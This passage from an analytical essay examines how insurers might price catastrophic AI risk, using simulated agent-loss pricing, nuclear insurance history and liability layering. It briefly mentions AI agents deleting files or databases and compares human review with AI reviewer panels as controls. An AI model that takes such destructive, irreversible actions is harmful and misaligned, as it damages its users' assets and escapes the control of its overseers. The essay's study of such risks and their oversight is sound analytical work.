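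The choice matters fairly little for a policy with a $5 million limit, but it determines whether an average loss exists for anyone who has to bear the whole loss. Experts could defend any of these rows, since a robotaxi resembles a car and a coding agent resembles other software. A few years of data would improve the estimate of ε before that of ξ. If 500 companies used such a system for a year, about ten would have an extreme failure, which is enough for a rough estimate of ε but nearly useless for estimating ξ.

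Perrier's own example shows how easily judgement can go wrong. It describes a company that uses AI to forecast demand, pick goods in a warehouse and deliver them. The forecasting AI's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, and 2% of the time its error comes from a second distribution meant to represent extreme mistakes. But that distribution has a mean of only 3.74. The chance of an overestimate of more than 10 is about 5% under this "extreme" distribution, compared with 16% under the ordinary one. The "extreme" distribution gives the higher chance only for errors above about 30.

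In one of Perrier's simulations, using AI at all three stages lowered the average total from 13.0 to 11.8 but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. Perrier presents the model as a toy, and the tail is fatter because the model assumes that AI adds rare extreme failures. The method is useful for working out what follows from such an assumption, including how a failure at one stage affects the next, but it provides no evidence that the assumption is true.

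### Simulated agent losses

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* bases its prices on traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. It scores each action, mainly by how hard it is to reverse, and combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets. The expected claim is

p · v · (1 − ρ) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where p is the chance of a loss, v is the share attributable to the agent, ρ is the share the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the limit. Deleting a file might therefore cost almost nothing in a test folder and a great deal in a bank's records.

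In 25,000 simulated tasks, a single price for every customer differed from the expected claim by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for prices based on traces and customer details. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000–20,000 per task. In a further simulation, they gradually left, which raised the price for everyone else.

The losses came from fixed rules that use much the same information as the prices, so the low error of $569 mostly means that the pricing method recovered those rules. Real outcomes were much harder to predict. On 5,000 real records from coding agents, the risk score ranked a bad outcome above a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

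The dollar amounts are the weakest part because they rest on 31 public cases and a set of scenarios. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 loss labels, but according to the paper, this supports the validity of the labels and not the size of the losses. The paper presents its results as a way to compare policies rather than as actual rates.

Its findings about control probably depend less on the exact amounts. Accurate prices left the worst losses unchanged, because the right premium doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database. On 1,000 real coding records, reviewing the riskiest 18.8% of tasks gave the same estimated protection as a panel of AI reviewers that examined 51.3%. For an insurer that can't estimate the tail, paying someone to approve irreversible actions may be better value than refining the price.

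The paper also found that accurate prices did not keep the insurer solvent. Even with the heaviest surcharge for extreme losses, premiums covered claims and administrative costs only 79.8% of the time. That surcharge cut the share of simulated deployments worth insuring from 100% to 51.5%, or to 67.5% with the best controls.

A common shock makes this worse. If a shock has probability q each year, the paper shows that the standard deviation of the average claim can never fall below

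√(q(1 − q)) × (average claim in a shock − average claim otherwise)

however many policies the insurer sells. In Gen Re's example, a shock would add $800,000 to the average claim per policy at full limits, or $40,000 with the sub-limit. If q is 1%, the standard deviation is at least about $80,000 per policy in the first case and $4,000 in the second, compared with a premium of $15,000. The simulation can't supply q any more than the claims record can.

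### Did nuclear insurers price well without data?

Nuclear power seems to offer a hopeful precedent, because insurers had to price catastrophic accidents before any had happened. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that AI poses risks as large and uncertain as nuclear power did at first, and that mandatory insurance would help make AI safer. Trout and colleagues say nuclear pricing was "remarkably accurate" by the 1970s, despite very limited data.

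The claim comes from another of Trout's papers, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which relies on studies from 1981 and 1992. Premiums in the 1970s implied that a reactor core would suffer damage about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The Rasmussen Report, an official American safety study from 1975, estimated once in 20,000. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the insurers' estimate look much more accurate than the report's.

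One accident is very little evidence, however, because it is compatible with an expected number of accidents anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6, by the same calculation as for the July break-in. The longer record is a better test. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), the world's reactors had three to five core damage events in 10,000–15,000 reactor-years, depending on how one counts the three damaged cores at Fukushima.

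| Source | Chance of core damage per reactor-year | Events in 10,000–15,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance premiums in the 1970s | 1 in 400 | 25–38 expected |
| Worldwide record | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 | 3–5 observed |
| Cautious engineering figure | 1 in 10,000 | 1–1.5 expected |
| Rasmussen Report | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5–0.75 expected |

Measured against the whole record, the premiums were too high by a factor of 5 to 12, and the Rasmussen Report's estimate was too low by a factor of 4 to 10. The premiums may have been more accurate for their own decade, the 1970s, since Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that nuclear accidents and lesser incidents had become less frequent since then. But the 1970s had too few accidents to confirm this.

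A premium is also an imperfect record of what an insurer believed. If a policy that pays $100 million after an accident costs $250,000 a year, the price implies a one in 400 chance of an accident each year. But if half the premium covers expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, the insurer's estimate is one in 800. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that insurers usually charge high prices for new risks because they are unsure how large those risks are. After an accident, a premium that was high for this reason can be mistaken for a good forecast.

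Insurers also had to estimate only a small part of the severity distribution. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette found that the cost of nuclear accidents follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.55 (a tail index of about 1.8), so the average loss is infinite unless something limits it. Policy limits capped the insurers' losses, which let them stay in business without knowing the tail index. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) recounts that private insurers were wary of damages that could exceed any one company's resources, and that the US government would not accept unlimited liability either. Insurers joined a pool, now American Nuclear Insurers, so that no single company had too much at stake.

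Engineering models gave nuclear insurers a starting point for estimating how often accidents would happen. An engineer can break a meltdown into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a plant loses its main cooling once in ten years and has two backups, each of which fails one time in 100. If the backups fail independently, the core overheats once in 100,000 years. If a flood or fire also disables both backups in one loss of cooling out of 1,000, the core overheats about once in 9,000 years. The estimate can therefore be badly wrong when it misses a shared cause, but inspectors can still use the method to decide where to look. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums according to what they find.

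A company can calculate how often a payment agent's approval check and spending cap would both fail, much as a nuclear engineer does for two pumps. But pumps of the same design have long failure records, and a reactor changes little from year to year. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a language model can fail, and an update can change all of them at once. There is also no law that limits an AI developer's total liability, as nuclear law does for a plant operator.

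*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers price "known unknowns" fairly well, but that risks nobody had thought about ruin them. Its main example of such a risk is terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The failure of a major AI provider is already a known unknown by that standard, so insurers can at least exclude it, cap it or charge for it. However, the distinction is easier to draw after a disaster than before one, and insurers can know that a risk exists without knowing how to price it.

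### Who pays above each limit

Every cap passes the rest of the loss to somebody else.

| Arrangement | Who pays up to the limit | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy or sub-limit | The insurer | The customer, or the victims if the customer can't pay |
| Capped reinsurance | The reinsurer | The insurer |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | The insurer that issued the bond |
| Industry mutual | The member companies | The company at fault, or its victims |
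| Government backstop | Taxpayers, above the private layers | Victims, if the backstop has a ceiling |

Trout and colleagues think private insurers can cope with AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They expect governments to provide most of the cover above their $50 billion threshold.

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money in advance and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. The insurer can be sure of getting the money, but this funding is expensive, and such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Some economists and lawyers hope that the price of an AI bond would show how large investors think the risk is. But investors would have to estimate the risk from the same scarce evidence as insurers, and they would know less than the AI companies.

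A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Nuclear operators already have one, and Trout and colleagues suggest another for the leading AI developers, who could inspect one another and share the cost of safety research. Its main weakness would be its small number of members. If the owners of more than 90 American reactors split a $13 billion loss equally, each reactor's share would be about $140 million. Six AI developers would each owe about $2.2 billion, perhaps just when the disaster had reduced the whole industry's income.

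In the American nuclear liability scheme, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. If losses follow the exponent of 0.55, start at $20 million and cannot exceed $100 billion, the first layer pays roughly 8% of the expected total and the second roughly 32%. The remaining 60% lies above both layers, a level that fewer than 3% of accidents reach. These figures are only illustrative, because the exponent also reflects damage to the plant itself, which the scheme doesn't cover.

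A free government backstop can make companies less careful. The US government's terrorism scheme brought insurers back into the market after 2001, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it encouraged risk-taking. The nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net income so far, but no accident has been large enough to reach the government's layer of cover, so we can't tell from that income whether the government charged enough.
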